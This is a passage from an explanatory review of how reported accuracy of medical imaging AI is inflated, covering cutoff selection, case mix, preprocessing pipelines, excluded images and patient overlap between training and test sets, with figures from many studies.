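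Labelling errors can also raise a score. If one radiologist labels both the training and the test scans and regularly misses a type of faint tumour, the network learns to miss it too, and the test counts those misses as correct. *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis*, a review of AI that reads a blood protein test, therefore treats agreement with an expert and agreement with a separate confirmatory assay as different measures.

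Some of the error from flawed labels cancels out when two models are scored against the same labels. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found a strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test shared the reference standard's errors and the other did not. A hospital creates this situation when it compares a network trained on its own readers' labels with an outside product.

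### Where the team sets the cutoff

Each pair of sensitivity and specificity values is measured at one cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more disease but raises more false alarms, so two teams could publish quite different values for the same network and the same patients. The right cutoff depends on how much harm a missed case does, as with the 10% cutoff for ovarian tumours discussed earlier.

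The sound procedure is to choose the cutoff on the validation set and keep it fixed for the test set. Many teams instead look at the test results and pick the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This inflates both sensitivity and specificity, because the best cutoff for the test patients depends partly on chance. If a network's scores are pure noise, its true balanced accuracy is 50%, but choosing the cutoff after testing on 20 ill and 20 healthy patients will give about 59% on average. With 200 of each, it will give about 53%. Rutjes and colleagues found odds ratios 1.3 times as high in studies that chose the cutoff afterwards, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.9, which is consistent with a modest gain or none.

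A cutoff fixed in advance can work for one mix of patients and fail for another. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* describes a model for chronic lung disease in older women, with a cutoff set in a US cohort where about 10% had the disease. Among women who came to a Chinese hospital with symptoms, 17% had the disease, and the model detected 36.9% of those cases. The cutoff wasn't the only problem, because the model also ranked these women poorly, with an AUC of 0.69. The cutoff probably was the main problem for a pneumonia network in *NeuroPlast*, whose accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on outside X-rays although its AUC was still 0.949. The network detected nearly all the pneumonia but wrongly flagged 41% of the normal images.

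A team that picks a new cutoff at each hospital will report better figures than one that does not, and both may call the result external validation. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used the manufacturer's cutoff, as did Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, so their figures are those a hospital would get when it first installs the product.

### What two papers would have to share

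The simplest fair way to compare two models is to test both on the same patients, with the same labels and with cutoffs fixed beforehand. When the data are private, this is possible only if one hospital shares its model or its patient data with the other.

Failing that, both papers would need to use the same reference standard, publish a full table of their case mix, and give sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup. A reader could then reweight the results to a common case mix, which the two headline numbers alone don't allow. Suppose the model from the severity example reports 0.92 on its cohort with 80% severe cases, and a rival that finds 96% of severe and 78% of mild cases reports 0.82 on a cohort with 20%. With the first cohort's case mix, both models score 0.92. With the second's, the rival scores 0.82 and the first model 0.76.

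Subgroup AUCs are not enough to show which model has the higher AUC on the whole population. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, proved that one model can have a higher AUC than another in every subgroup, and in every mixture that leaves out at least one subgroup, yet a lower AUC when all the subgroups are mixed. This can happen because a pooled AUC also compares ill patients from one group with healthy patients from another. In one of their constructions with three groups, model A ranks patients perfectly within each group but gives everyone in the third group a higher score than everyone in the second, and everyone in the second a higher score than everyone in the first. Its AUC is 1 in each group but 0.67 when the three are mixed equally, while model B's AUC is 0.71 in every group and mixture.

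That example is artificial, but reversals also occur in practice. In 66 of 595 comparisons of methods for judging a language model's answers, one method won on each of four tasks but lost on some mixture of them. The data were not medical, so it is unknown how often this happens between hospitals. To rule out a reversal, a reader needs each patient's score, label and subgroup, which is close to what the critics of Google's breast screening system asked for.

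### Meta-analyses that pool the figures anyway

A meta-analysis of diagnostic studies usually works from one confusion matrix per study, which doesn't include results on shared patients or for subgroups. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, were more careful than most. They criticised earlier reviews for mixing unrelated tasks, took one result per study and excluded from the main analysis models that teams had chosen as best after the fact. Even so, their 17 studies on recognising lupus, an autoimmune disease, used tissue slides, retinal photographs, laser spectra and health records, and the accepted reference standards included expert consensus and three generations of diagnostic criteria.

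The pooled sensitivity for those 17 studies was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.94. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where a new study's true result would fall, was 0.53 to 0.99. The average is therefore fairly precise, but at a new hospital such a model might find anywhere from about half the cases to nearly all of them. For specificity in lupus kidney disease, the prediction interval was 0.19 to 1.00.

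The paper's abstract leads with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.94. These figures combine all 29 studies across three different tasks, and Wang and colleagues say nobody should use them to judge how well the models perform. They also rated the certainty of this evidence as high, although 22 of the 29 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

Their I² for sensitivity, the share of the spread between studies that chance does not explain, was a low 24%. Studies can still differ when I² is low, because the large chance variation among small studies can hide real differences. I² also depends on the method used to calculate it. In *Comparative accuracy of artificial intelligence versus manual interpretation in detecting pulmonary hypertension*, the I² for sensitivity was 27% in one statistical model and 84% in another.

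Other meta-analyses also build in some of the upward bias described above. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Imaging for Predicting Preoperative Extraprostatic Extension in Prostate Cancer* used the best-performing algorithm from each article and, where counts were missing, reconstructed them from the published ROC curve using the Youden index. According to its discussion, choosing the best algorithms may make the results overoptimistic. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* found 100 papers but could pool only 48 because the rest reported too little information. The papers also differed in whether they counted slides, patches, pixels or specimens.

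Pooling scores from different cohorts does not average out their biases, because most of them inflate accuracy. These include using healthy controls, reporting the best of several models and choosing cutoffs after seeing the results. A pooled figure is therefore a fair summary of published results but a poor guide to which model to buy.

Raja and Reddy (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, reviewed 58 studies with deep learning AUCs between 0.82 and 0.96. They declined to pool the results because the scans, datasets, outcome definitions and tests differed too much. They warn that a model with an AUC of 0.96 is not necessarily better than one with an AUC of 0.89.

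## Preprocessing choices that change the images and the test set

Two teams could use the same patients, labels and cutoff, keep test patients out of the training data, and still publish different scores because they processed the scans differently. Some preprocessing steps change the network's input, and others change which patients or parts of an image are scored in the test.

### A brain MRI pipeline in order

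A brain MRI scan is a block of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A typical pipeline applies up to six steps to the scan before a network receives it.

1. Reorientation. Scanners store voxels in different orders, so the software turns every head to face the same way. This loses no information, but an error in the file's description of itself can swap left and right, which is hard to notice in an organ as symmetrical as the brain.
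2. Resampling. The software recalculates every scan on one grid, often with 1 mm voxels. A finer scan loses detail, and a scan with 5 mm slices gains in-between values that nobody measured.
3. Intensity scaling. The software cuts off the most extreme brightness values, then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Cutting off extremes can flatten the brightest part of a lesion, and a large tumour shifts the average used to scale the healthy tissue.
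4. Bias-field correction. The scanner's coils make some parts of the head brighter than others. An algorithm, commonly one named N4, estimates this smooth shading and removes it. Widespread swelling can also look like smooth shading, so the algorithm may remove some of that too.
5. Skull stripping. The software deletes the skull, eyes and scalp. If a tumour lies at the surface of the brain, it may delete part of the tumour as well.
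6. Registration. The software aligns the brain with a standard template. Affine registration shifts, turns and stretches the whole head, while deformable registration also bends it locally until each structure lines up. Bending makes patients easier to compare, but it can hide the shrinkage of particular structures that is a sign of dementia.

### Eight levels of processing on the same scans

*How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much preprocessing matters by processing 20,000 brain scans from 26 public datasets at eight levels.

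| Level | Processing | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Crop or pad around the head | 1.9 |
| P1 | P0 plus basic spatial standardisation | 3.4 |
| P2 | P1 plus intensity scaling | 4.9 |
| P3 | P2 plus bias-field correction | 60.1 |
| P4 | P2 plus skull stripping | 31.9 |
| P5 | P2 plus affine registration | 6.7 |
| P6 | P2 plus deformable registration | 178.5 |
| P7 | P2 plus bias-field correction, skull stripping and affine registration | 89.1 |

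At each level they trained the same network on the unlabelled scans, using two versions of a method that hides parts of each scan and has the network predict them. They then froze the network and tested how useful its output was for four tasks: predicting whether a brain tumour carries a mutation in the IDH gene (495 patients), detecting mild cognitive impairment (235 scans), estimating a person's age (3,578 scans) and outlining tumours (1,350 scans).

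Training collapsed at P0 and P1 during the first pass through the scans, so P2 was the lightest level that worked. Pang and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the unscaled brightness values. Choosing the best level for each task instead of P2 raised an overall score by 3.4 percentage points with one training method and 1.8 with the other. Tumour outlining gained almost nothing, but that task was a weak test of preprocessing because the organisations that released the scans had already stripped the skulls and registered the brains.

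Pang and colleagues identify mild cognitive impairment as the clearest case for heavy processing. With one training method, the AUC rose from 0.676 at P2 to 0.753 at P7. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is −0.04 to +0.21, so the true effect could be zero or very large. Of the 24 comparisons between P2 and the best level, one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It was in age estimation, where bias-field correction cut the average error from 2.98 to 2.76 years.

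That count is weaker evidence against heavy processing than it looks. In 13 of the 24 comparisons, the significance test had only five pairs of scores, one for each cross-validation fold. The test randomly flips the signs of the five differences, which gives 32 possible arrangements. Even if the heavier level won in all five folds, the p-value could not fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Four of the 13 comparisons reached 0.0625, each with an AUC gain of about 0.08. In six other comparisons P2 was itself the best level, which left only five that could have reached significance, and one did. However, Pang and colleagues picked the best level after seeing the scores, which exaggerates the gains.

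The effect could be larger for a hospital that trains its own network on a few hundred patients. When Pang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the labelled scans alone, the AUC for the IDH mutation was 0.685 at level P2 and 0.794 at level P6. P2 was the best level for cognitive impairment, with an AUC of 0.666. A team that tries several pipelines and publishes the best one can therefore gain about as much AUC as many papers report for a new network design.

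Performance can fall further when new scans are processed differently from the training scans. The network that scored 0.753 was trained on P7 scans, and it scored only 0.638 when the cognitive impairment scans were processed at P2. But a network trained on P2 scans improved from 0.676 to 0.729 when it was given P7 scans. A second hospital that downloaded the first network and skipped a few steps it considered routine might conclude that the published figure was wrong.

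Fan, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *CT-PrepAgent* that the best preprocessing for CT also depends on the task. They trained the same kind of network on scans prepared in four ways. On 16 abdominal test scans, the average Dice coefficient for 15 organs and other structures was 0.637 with one fixed recipe and 0.699 with a recipe that a language model chose from a short list. On bones, the fixed recipe was better, at 0.708 against 0.687.

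### A network that needed the right crop

Networks can also do the registration itself. In 2025 the organisers of the LUMIR challenge, a competition for registration methods, reported that networks trained only on T1-weighted brain scans, a common type of MRI, also beat older methods on types of scan that were not in their training data. The older methods compute each alignment through repeated small adjustments and need no training data.

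*The LUMirage* (Jena, Chaudhari and Gee, 2025) tested this independently with a leading network, VFA, which had been trained on volumes of 192 × 160 × 224 voxels. The new scans measured 208 × 256 × 256, and VFA did far worse on them until Jena and colleagues cropped them to the training size. Changing the convention for which way the head faces made no significant difference.

Scoring choices also changed the results. To score a registration, software moves the outlines of brain structures from one scan to the other and measures their overlap with the Dice coefficient. A different way of rounding these outlines to whole voxels changed VFA's coefficient by about ten points. The gap between VFA and the best older method also depended on the set of outlines. With a set that divides the brain into 133 parts, VFA averaged 0.595 and the older method 0.729. With a coarser set, they scored 0.823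 and 0.836.

On T2-weighted scans, which VFA had not trained on, it averaged 0.552 against 0.796 and 0.820 for the two older methods, the opposite of the organisers' conclusion. On macaque brains, the organisers had placed VFA well behind, but Jena and colleagues found it nearly level. They suggest that poorly designed preprocessing in the original evaluation could explain the difference. VFA's low score with the 133-part outlines also contradicted the challenge. They could only speculate that preprocessing and the rounding of outlines were responsible, because the organisers had not specified their evaluation conditions.

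Their own evaluation is not neutral either, since they develop FireANTs, the software that ran the older methods. In the T1-weighted comparison, they also discarded the lowest 5% of each method's scores to make the estimates more robust, but any failed registrations would appear among those scores.

### Leaving out the images that are hard to read

In many studies, researchers discard blurred or badly lit images before testing. Suppose a network is right on 95% of clear images and 70% of poor ones, and a fifth of a clinic's images are poor. Its accuracy in the clinic is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but a team that drops the poor images will report an accuracy of 95%.

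Eye screening gives the best measurements of how often this matters, because its photographs are often taken in ordinary clinics through undilated pupils. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI systems for diabetic retinopathy in clinical use, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable. In one study it covers, the software rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a Thai programme in which the system rejected 8% to 39%. But in *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, 1,992 of 1,996 photographs from one screening programme were usable.

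A study that discards unusable images tests the network on people with healthier eyes. *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* reports retinal detachment in 1.2% of patients whose images yielded a reference measurement of the optic nerve and in 10.0% of patients whose images did not. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders rejected 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of the 50 had a cataract.

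A Liberian study shows how excluding people can affect reported accuracy. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reported 90.9% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity for retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist. The study enrolled 1,612 people but excluded 23 who were under 18 and 232 whose eyes the camera could not photograph well enough, nearly all because of dense cataracts. Of the remaining 1,357, another 159 had no eye that the human graders could assess. These included 28 of the 80 people who already knew they had diabetes, the group that most needs the test.

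The sensitivity of 90.9% means that the system caught 10 of 11 cases among people with usable images. Eight of those 11 cases were among the 52 known diabetics with a usable image. If the disease was equally common among the 28 known diabetics without one, about four more cases went uncounted, and the system caught 10 of about 15, or two-thirds. If the clinic referred everyone with an unusable image, sensitivity would stay high, but specificity would fall from 99.7% to about 88%. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of AI for another retinal disease, describes the same trade-off. Sam and colleagues referred 739 people whose eyes needed a closer look, but only 218 attended the eye clinic.

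Excluding ungradable images had a smaller effect in a Danish study of software used by ten general practices. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) reported results with and without the 18.6% of images that two specialists judged ungradable. The software itself rejected none. It caught 14 of 19 diseased eyes (73.7%) with all images and 12 of 15 (80.0%) without the ungradable ones, while the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.84. With so few diseased eyes, chance could easily account for these differences. The two specialists agreed on whether an image was gradable 89.2% of the time, so another pair of experts would have produced a somewhat different test set from the same photographs.

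Whole scans also drop out before any doctor judges their quality. Fan and colleagues ran their CT system on 60 raw studies from two private collections. The system produced an input that passed automatic checks for 42 studies, compared with 37 for expert-written rules. Hospital archives mix usable series with test shots, duplicates and files with broken geometry, so a paper that starts from "the 1,000 available scans" may already have left out many patients.

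### Steps that need the answer first

Some teams keep only the slice that shows the lesion best. Choosing it requires someone who already knows the lesion is there, and testing on one slice per patient removes most chances for a false alarm. A network that wrongly flags 5% of healthy slices has a specificity of 95% on one slice per patient, but it would flag five slices on average in a 100-slice scan of a healthy patient. Healthy patients have no lesion to guide the choice, so the team must use another rule, such as taking the middle slice. The network may then learn to recognize which rule was used to choose a slice.

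Cropping images by hand around a known tumour tells the network where to look, and the size of the crop can give away the diagnosis. If the team enlarges every crop to the same dimensions, small tumours look blurrier than large ones, and the blur becomes a clue because larger tumours are more often malignant. Cropping is reasonable for testing whether a network can classify lumps that a radiologist has already found, but the score then doesn't measure how well the network finds lumps. If software that finds 85% of malignant tumours replaced the radiologist, and the classifier recognised 90% of those it received, the two together would catch about 77%.

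### A tissue filter that nobody described

Automatic steps can also exclude hard material without anyone deciding to do so. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, found an example when they rebuilt a published method from its description because its code was not available. The method looks for artifacts on digitised tissue slides, such as blurred areas, folds, air bubbles and pen marks. It adds noise to a patch of the slide, then uses a network trained on clean tissue to restore the original. Areas that the network restores badly are probably artifacts.

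The published description gave no filter for separating tissue from blank glass. Any working version needs one, because false alarms on the glass would otherwise dominate the results. Moutselos and Maglogiannis used a common type that keeps a pixel if its colour is strong enough or it is dark enough. Blur makes tissue paler and brighter, so the filter discarded badly blurred tissue as glass.

The filter excluded 41.4% of the area that annotators had marked as out of focus, but only 2.6% of the area marked as air bubbles. Excluded areas never count as misses. The method's sensitivity to blur was therefore 0.892 on the areas that remained and 0.527 on everything the annotators had marked, a difference of 0.36 from one unreported step. According to Moutselos and Maglogiannis, a looser threshold would not solve the problem, because simple filters of this kind measure the properties that blur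 destroys. They suggest a network trained to recognise blurred tissue as tissue, but did not test one. They also did not build a second simple filter, so the effect of swapping filters could be larger than 0.36.

Their check can be done without any data, by working out which image property a filter measures and whether the disease or defect changes it. For example, a quality filter that rejects low-contrast chest X-rays might reject those showing lungs clouded by severe pneumonia.

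They then tested which of the original findings still held. They used the F1 score, which here equals the Dice coefficient, and compared the method with GrandQC, a detector that other researchers had trained on 420 carefully annotated slides.

| Finding | Published | Rebuilt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 without and with an extra training objective | 0.750 and 0.784 | 0.673 and 0.688 | Improvement survived, but was smaller |
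| F1 of the method and of GrandQC | 0.784 and 0.762 | 0.688 and 0.755 | Order reversed, with neither order statistically supported |
| Sensitivity to pen marks | 0.866 | 0.526 | Not reproduced |
| Sensitivity to blur | 0.953 | 0.892 or 0.527 | Depends on how the filter's exclusions count |

The extra objective trains the network to represent clean tissue and artifacts differently. The improvement appeared again with a new random seed and was four to five times the difference between the two seeds. But it came from better detection of pen marks, not of the folds and air bubbles that the original team designed the objective for.

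The comparison with GrandQC was inconclusive. GrandQC scored 0.062 higher than the rebuilt method, but the interval for this difference ran from −0.068 to +0.213. The test set had 24 slides, but four of them held 70% of the scored artifact area, so it provided about as much information as six equally weighted slides. The result also depended on whether dark spots were scored, because GrandQC detects them but the annotators had not marked them. Leaving that category out cut GrandQC's score from 0.755 to 0.691, level with the rebuilt method.

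Some of the other shortfalls may come from missing details. The original team trained on 63,000 patches of clean tissue, but the rebuilt pipeline got only 2,185 from its 16 training slides. The published description omitted the spacing between patches, the minimum share of tissue in a patch and the magnification, and it gave the number of training slides as 16, 24 and 14 in different places. Moutselos and Maglogiannis could measure the shortfalls only because the slides and annotations are public, so outsiders could not do the same for a private dataset.

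### Processing already inside public data

Public datasets also have hidden preprocessing. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, studied it in networks that speed up MRI. An MRI scanner records a grid of frequencies called k-space, which software converts into an image. The centre of the grid holds broad shapes and the edges hold fine detail. Filling in only part of the grid shortens the scan, and a network can learn to make up for the missing part.

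Developers need complete raw grids to train and test such a network, but few databases offer them. Many developers therefore download finished images, convert them back into grids and delete part of the data. But many scanners enlarge their images by surrounding the measured grid with zeros, which leaves the real measurements in the centre, where developers usually delete the least. When Shimron and colleagues doubled the grid this way, sampling patterns that kept 17% of it kept 24% of the real measurements, or 38% if they favoured the centre more strongly. A claimed sixfold speed-up was therefore about fourfold with the first pattern and less than threefold with the second.

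One experiment measured the effect of preprocessing on scores by training three reconstruction methods on processed and unprocessed versions of raw knee scans. Padding the data with zeros to double the grid size cut the measured error by 26% to 42%. Heavy JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save storage space, cut the deep network's error by 36% to 44% while making the images look worse. The error fell because the reference images had gone through the same processing, which made them easier to match. A network trained on zero-padded data did 47% worse on data without the padding. The main test set was 122 slices from only seven people, but the direction of the effect was the same for all three methods.

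Processing the data can change how methods rank. In one setting that Shimron and colleagues tested, a deep network and an older method without a neural network had the same error on unpadded data, 0.0131. On padded data, the error was 0.0081 for the deep network and 0.0098 for the older method. This weakens the argument, made by some researchers, that processed data still gives a fair ranking because every method benefits equally. Shimron and colleagues also object that papers compare absolute figures such as the speed-up, so a team that used raw data would look uncompetitive.

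Checking for zeros at the edge of the grid will not catch every case. Most clinical scanners skip some measurements and calculate them from the overlapping views of several receiver coils. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, analysed what happens when a database presents the completed grid as fully measured. A network is then scored partly on how well it matches calculated values. In a simulation with a 32 × 32 image, this slightly lowered the theoretical limit on the measured error. Their analysis covers only linear methods, so the size of the effect on deep networks is unknown.

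### What a paper must state for others to rebuild its pipeline

A second team cannot reproduce preprocessing described only as "we normalised and cropped the images". A full description needs the software versions, settings and manual steps on the CLAIM checklist, and the failures above suggest what else it should include.

1. The order of the steps, the final voxel size and the crop in voxels. VFA worked only with the right crop.
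2. The rule for scaling brightness, with the cut-off values and the region over which the software calculated the average.
3. Any mask or filter that separates tissue from background, and the share of each type of lesion that it removes. Sensitivity should also appear with the removed areas counted.
4. For slides and other images cut into pieces, the size, spacing and magnification of the pieces and the minimum tissue in each.
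5. The number of patients, scans and pieces left after every step. A second team that gets 2,185 patches where the paper reports 63,000 knows at once that it has done something differently.
6. Who or what rejected images, by which rule and whether they knew the diagnosis, together with the results when rejected images count as errors or as referrals. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* excluded 442 of its 2,094 eye images "for different reasons", which another team could not repeat.
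7. What happened to the data before the team received them, including scanner processing and compression. Shimron and colleagues ask the people who run databases to publish this.
8. The steps after the network has run, such as smoothing, thresholds and the way software transfers outlines between scans, and which data the team used to set them.
9. Which steps learned anything from the data, such as an average brightness or a selection of features, and whether the team ran them before dividing the patients.

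Released code would supply most of these details, but not the manual choices or the history of the data. A hospital that can't release its scans can run its pipeline on one public scan and publish the result. Another team could then process the same scan and compare the two outputs voxel by voxel before attributing a different score to differences between patients.

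## Images of the same patient in both training and test sets

An image-level split assigns images to the training and test sets at random, regardless of which patient they came from, while a patient-level split keeps all of a patient's images in the same set. On the Duke breast scans, a network that failed on new patients was nearly perfect under an image-level split, which put near-copies of its test slices, with the same labels, in the training set. The same can happen whenever a pipeline cuts one patient's data into pieces, such as tiles of a tissue slide or short windows of a brain recording.

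Suppose each patient contributes 13 slices and the team puts a random 80% of all slices in the training set. For any test slice, the chance that the patient's other 12 slices are all in the test set too is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion, so practically every test slice comes from a patient who also appears in training. On average, 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 of that patient's other slices are in the training set. Even with only three images per patient, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

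Jun Cheng's public collection of brain tumour scans on Figshare has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 per patient. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined a later collection that reused some of these slices. They could trace 201 of its 1,600 test images to Cheng's patients, and 192 of those had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

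### Near-perfect accuracy on random diagnoses

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much accuracy rises when images of the same person are in both the training and test sets. They took eight slices per person from brain MRI scans of healthy people and of people with Alzheimer's or newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease. They then trained three networks to tell patients from healthy people, once with each person's slices kept in the same set and once with all the slices shuffled before the split. The table gives the average accuracy of the three networks on test slices.

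| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 67.0% | 96.7% | 29.7 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 68.4% | 95.8% | 27.4 |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 47.7% | 94.8% | 47.1 |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 49.4% | 95.5% | 46.1 |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 43.7 |

The abstract gives gains of 29 to 55%. The 55% figure matches the largest gain by any one network on the Versilia data, where the average was 46 points.

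For the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each person in the OASIS set a random diagnosis. A scan cannot predict a random label, so the networks scored about 50% when all of a person's slices were kept in the same set. When slices were shuffled between the training and test sets, the networks scored 94% to 96%, which they could only do by recognising people. In the Parkinson's rows, the networks could not detect the disease at all, yet a slice-level split would have let the team publish an accuracy of 95%.

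Versilia is a private hospital dataset, so this is one of the few measurements of leakage on data that outsiders cannot audit. Versilia is also as small as many clinical cohorts. When Yagis and colleagues cut the OASIS set to 34 people, accuracy fell to 55% when they split the data by person but rose to 99% when they split it by slice.

Hon and Khan had earlier reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 OASIS scans, and their released code split the data by slice. With a similar network, Yagis and colleagues got about 97% when they split by slice and 66% when they split by person. They listed nine published papers that clearly split by slice, with accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. Another nine probably had this or another form of leakage, and two gave too little information to tell.

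When they split the data by person, their networks also memorised much of the training data, so better-tuned networks might have narrowed the gap. They cite an independent study of 666 people in which Wen and colleagues found a smaller but still large gap, with balanced accuracy of 79% when splitting by person and up to 100% when splitting by slice.

### Retinal scans and tissue tiles

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image tissue, such as the retina, as a stack of slices. In one public set of breast scans, neighbouring slices are about 18 micrometres apart and share structure and noise. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained a small network on three public OCT collections. Shuffling the images before splitting them, so that neighbouring slices could fall in both the training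 and test sets, raised test accuracy from 93.5% to 97.8% on the breast scans, from 60.3% to 89.9% on a retinal set of 45 people, and from 66.9% to 77.0% on a much larger retinal set.

That larger set, released by Kermany and colleagues, had over 14,500 downloads. Its second version came already divided into training and test images, but 92% of the test images belonged to patients who were also in the training set. The network scored 91.1% on this split, higher than with random shuffling, which Tampu and colleagues attribute to overlap between the images themselves as well as the patients. It scored 70.4% on the third version, which has no shared patients. Researchers who use an official split can therefore get inflated accuracy without making a mistake themselves. Keeping each scan's slices together may also fail to prevent overlap if the hospital scanned the same spot several times.

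Tiles cut from pathology slides cause the same problem. *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Marcolini and colleagues, 2019) found inflated scores whenever tiles from one patient were in both the training and test sets. The inflation reached 41%, according to Tampu and colleagues. Many of the studies that Bussola and colleagues considered split their data by patient, but six did not mention doing so.

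### Four networks on 3,064 tumour slices

Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, repeated the comparison in November 2026 on Cheng's collection, where the task is to distinguish three types of tumour. They trained four networks, all pretrained on everyday photographs, with two versions of five-fold cross-validation. The first kept each patient's slices in a single fold. The second shuffled the slices, which left 224 of the 233 patients with slices in more than one fold. Each fold had the same number of slices of each tumour type in both versions, so the mix of tumour types could not explain a difference in results.

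| Network | Balanced accuracy, split by patient | Split by image | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.939 | 0.982 | 0.043 (0.024–0.067) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.925 | 0.971 | 0.046 (0.028–0.069) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.925 | 0.967 | 0.042 (0.024–0.063) |
| DenseNet121 | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.032 (0.014–0.053) |

ResNet50 misclassified 164 slices when patients were kept apart and only 45 when slices were shuffled, so the four-point gain hides most of the errors. Shuffling also made the model's confidence look more trustworthy, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3. Li and Oluwadare found no exact duplicates among the images, so a team that only removed duplicates would have missed the leak.

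They then retrained ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with three new splits and two new training seeds. The gains, between 0.031 and 0.047, persisted, but ResNet50's slight lead over DenseNet121 under the image-level split in the original run did not recur.

Comparing two splits changes the test slices along with the training slices, so Li and Oluwadare trained 72 more networks with the test slices held fixed. In some runs, the training set included other slices from the test patients. The control runs replaced these with the same number of slices from other patients with the same tumour types. They used two of the five folds and varied the share of eligible test patients with slices in training from 25% to 100%.

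At 100%, the runs with slices from the test patients beat the controls by 0.059 for ResNet50 and 0.045 for DenseNet121 on one fold, but only by 0.002 and 0.019 on the other. Only the 0.059 gain remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The gain did not grow steadily as more test patients appeared in training, as it should if recognising them were the whole explanation. All 16 estimates for the exposed patients were positive, but they come from overlapping data, so they are not independent.

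The experiment also cannot show whether a network recognises the patient, the scanner or the position of the tumour, since slices from one patient share all of these. When Li and Oluwadare blanked out the tumour, their networks still scored 0.80 to 0.93, so the rest of the image contained many clues. But such scores are hard to interpret, because a blanked image is unlike anything in the training set.

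Some patient identifiers differ only in their final letter. If those belong to the same people, the collection has 209 patients and the patient-level split leaked too. Leaving out the slices that this would affect raised ResNet50's gain to 0.050. The collection is public, but the preprint came without the code and the lists of splits, so outsiders would have to rebuild both.

### Why the gain was thirty points in one study and four in another

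A simple model explains most of the difference. Suppose a network recognises a share *r* of the test images as belonging to patients in the training set and labels them all correctly. It classifies the rest with accuracy *a*, the accuracy it would have on new patients. Its measured accuracy is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*, and the gain from leakage is *r*(1 − *a*). For a given *r*, the gain is larger when *a* is lower.

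In the experiment with random diagnoses, *a* was about 0.5 and the measured accuracy about 0.95, so *r* was about 0.9. With that value, the formula predicts gains of 30, 28, 47 and 46 points for the four real datasets of Yagis and colleagues. The measured gains were 30, 27, 47 and 46.

The tumour networks already scored 0.925 to 0.946 on new patients, probably because a tumour is much easier to see than early Alzheimer's disease. Even with *r* = 0.9, they could have gained only five to seven points. Their actual gains imply an *r* between 0.56 and 0.70. The lower *r* may be due to shorter training, since Li and Oluwadare ran 10 passes through the data and Yagis and colleagues ran 50, which leaves more time to memorise. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, an October 2026 benchmark on a related tumour collection, similarly found that accuracy fell by 3.3 to 7.8 points when all of a patient's images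 were kept in the same set.

Tampu and colleagues also suggest that patient overlap inflates accuracy less on easier tasks. For their largest retinal dataset, the formula gives an *r* of only 0.3, probably because their network was too small to memorise thousands of patients.

Leakage therefore inflates accuracy most on the tasks that networks perform worst. A small increase from leakage on an easy task does not mean that the same split would be harmless on a difficult one, such as predicting a patient's response to treatment.

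### Eyes, blood cells and teeth

A patient can also appear in both the training and test sets even if no scan is cut up. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, studied a public collection with photographs of both eyes of each patient. If a team randomly assigns 70% of the photographs to the training set, the other eye of a patient in the test set has about a 70% chance of being in the training set.

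They trained one network with no patient in both the training and test sets, and another after moving images of 362 test patients' left eyes into the training set. They tested both on images of those patients' right eyes. Over three repetitions, the network trained on the left eyes had an AUC 0.012 higher on average. On 276 eyes from patients new to both networks, it scored 0.004 lower, so it was not better in general. The gain was similar each time (0.010 to 0.014), but in the repetition they tested for significance, chance could explain it (p = 0.17).

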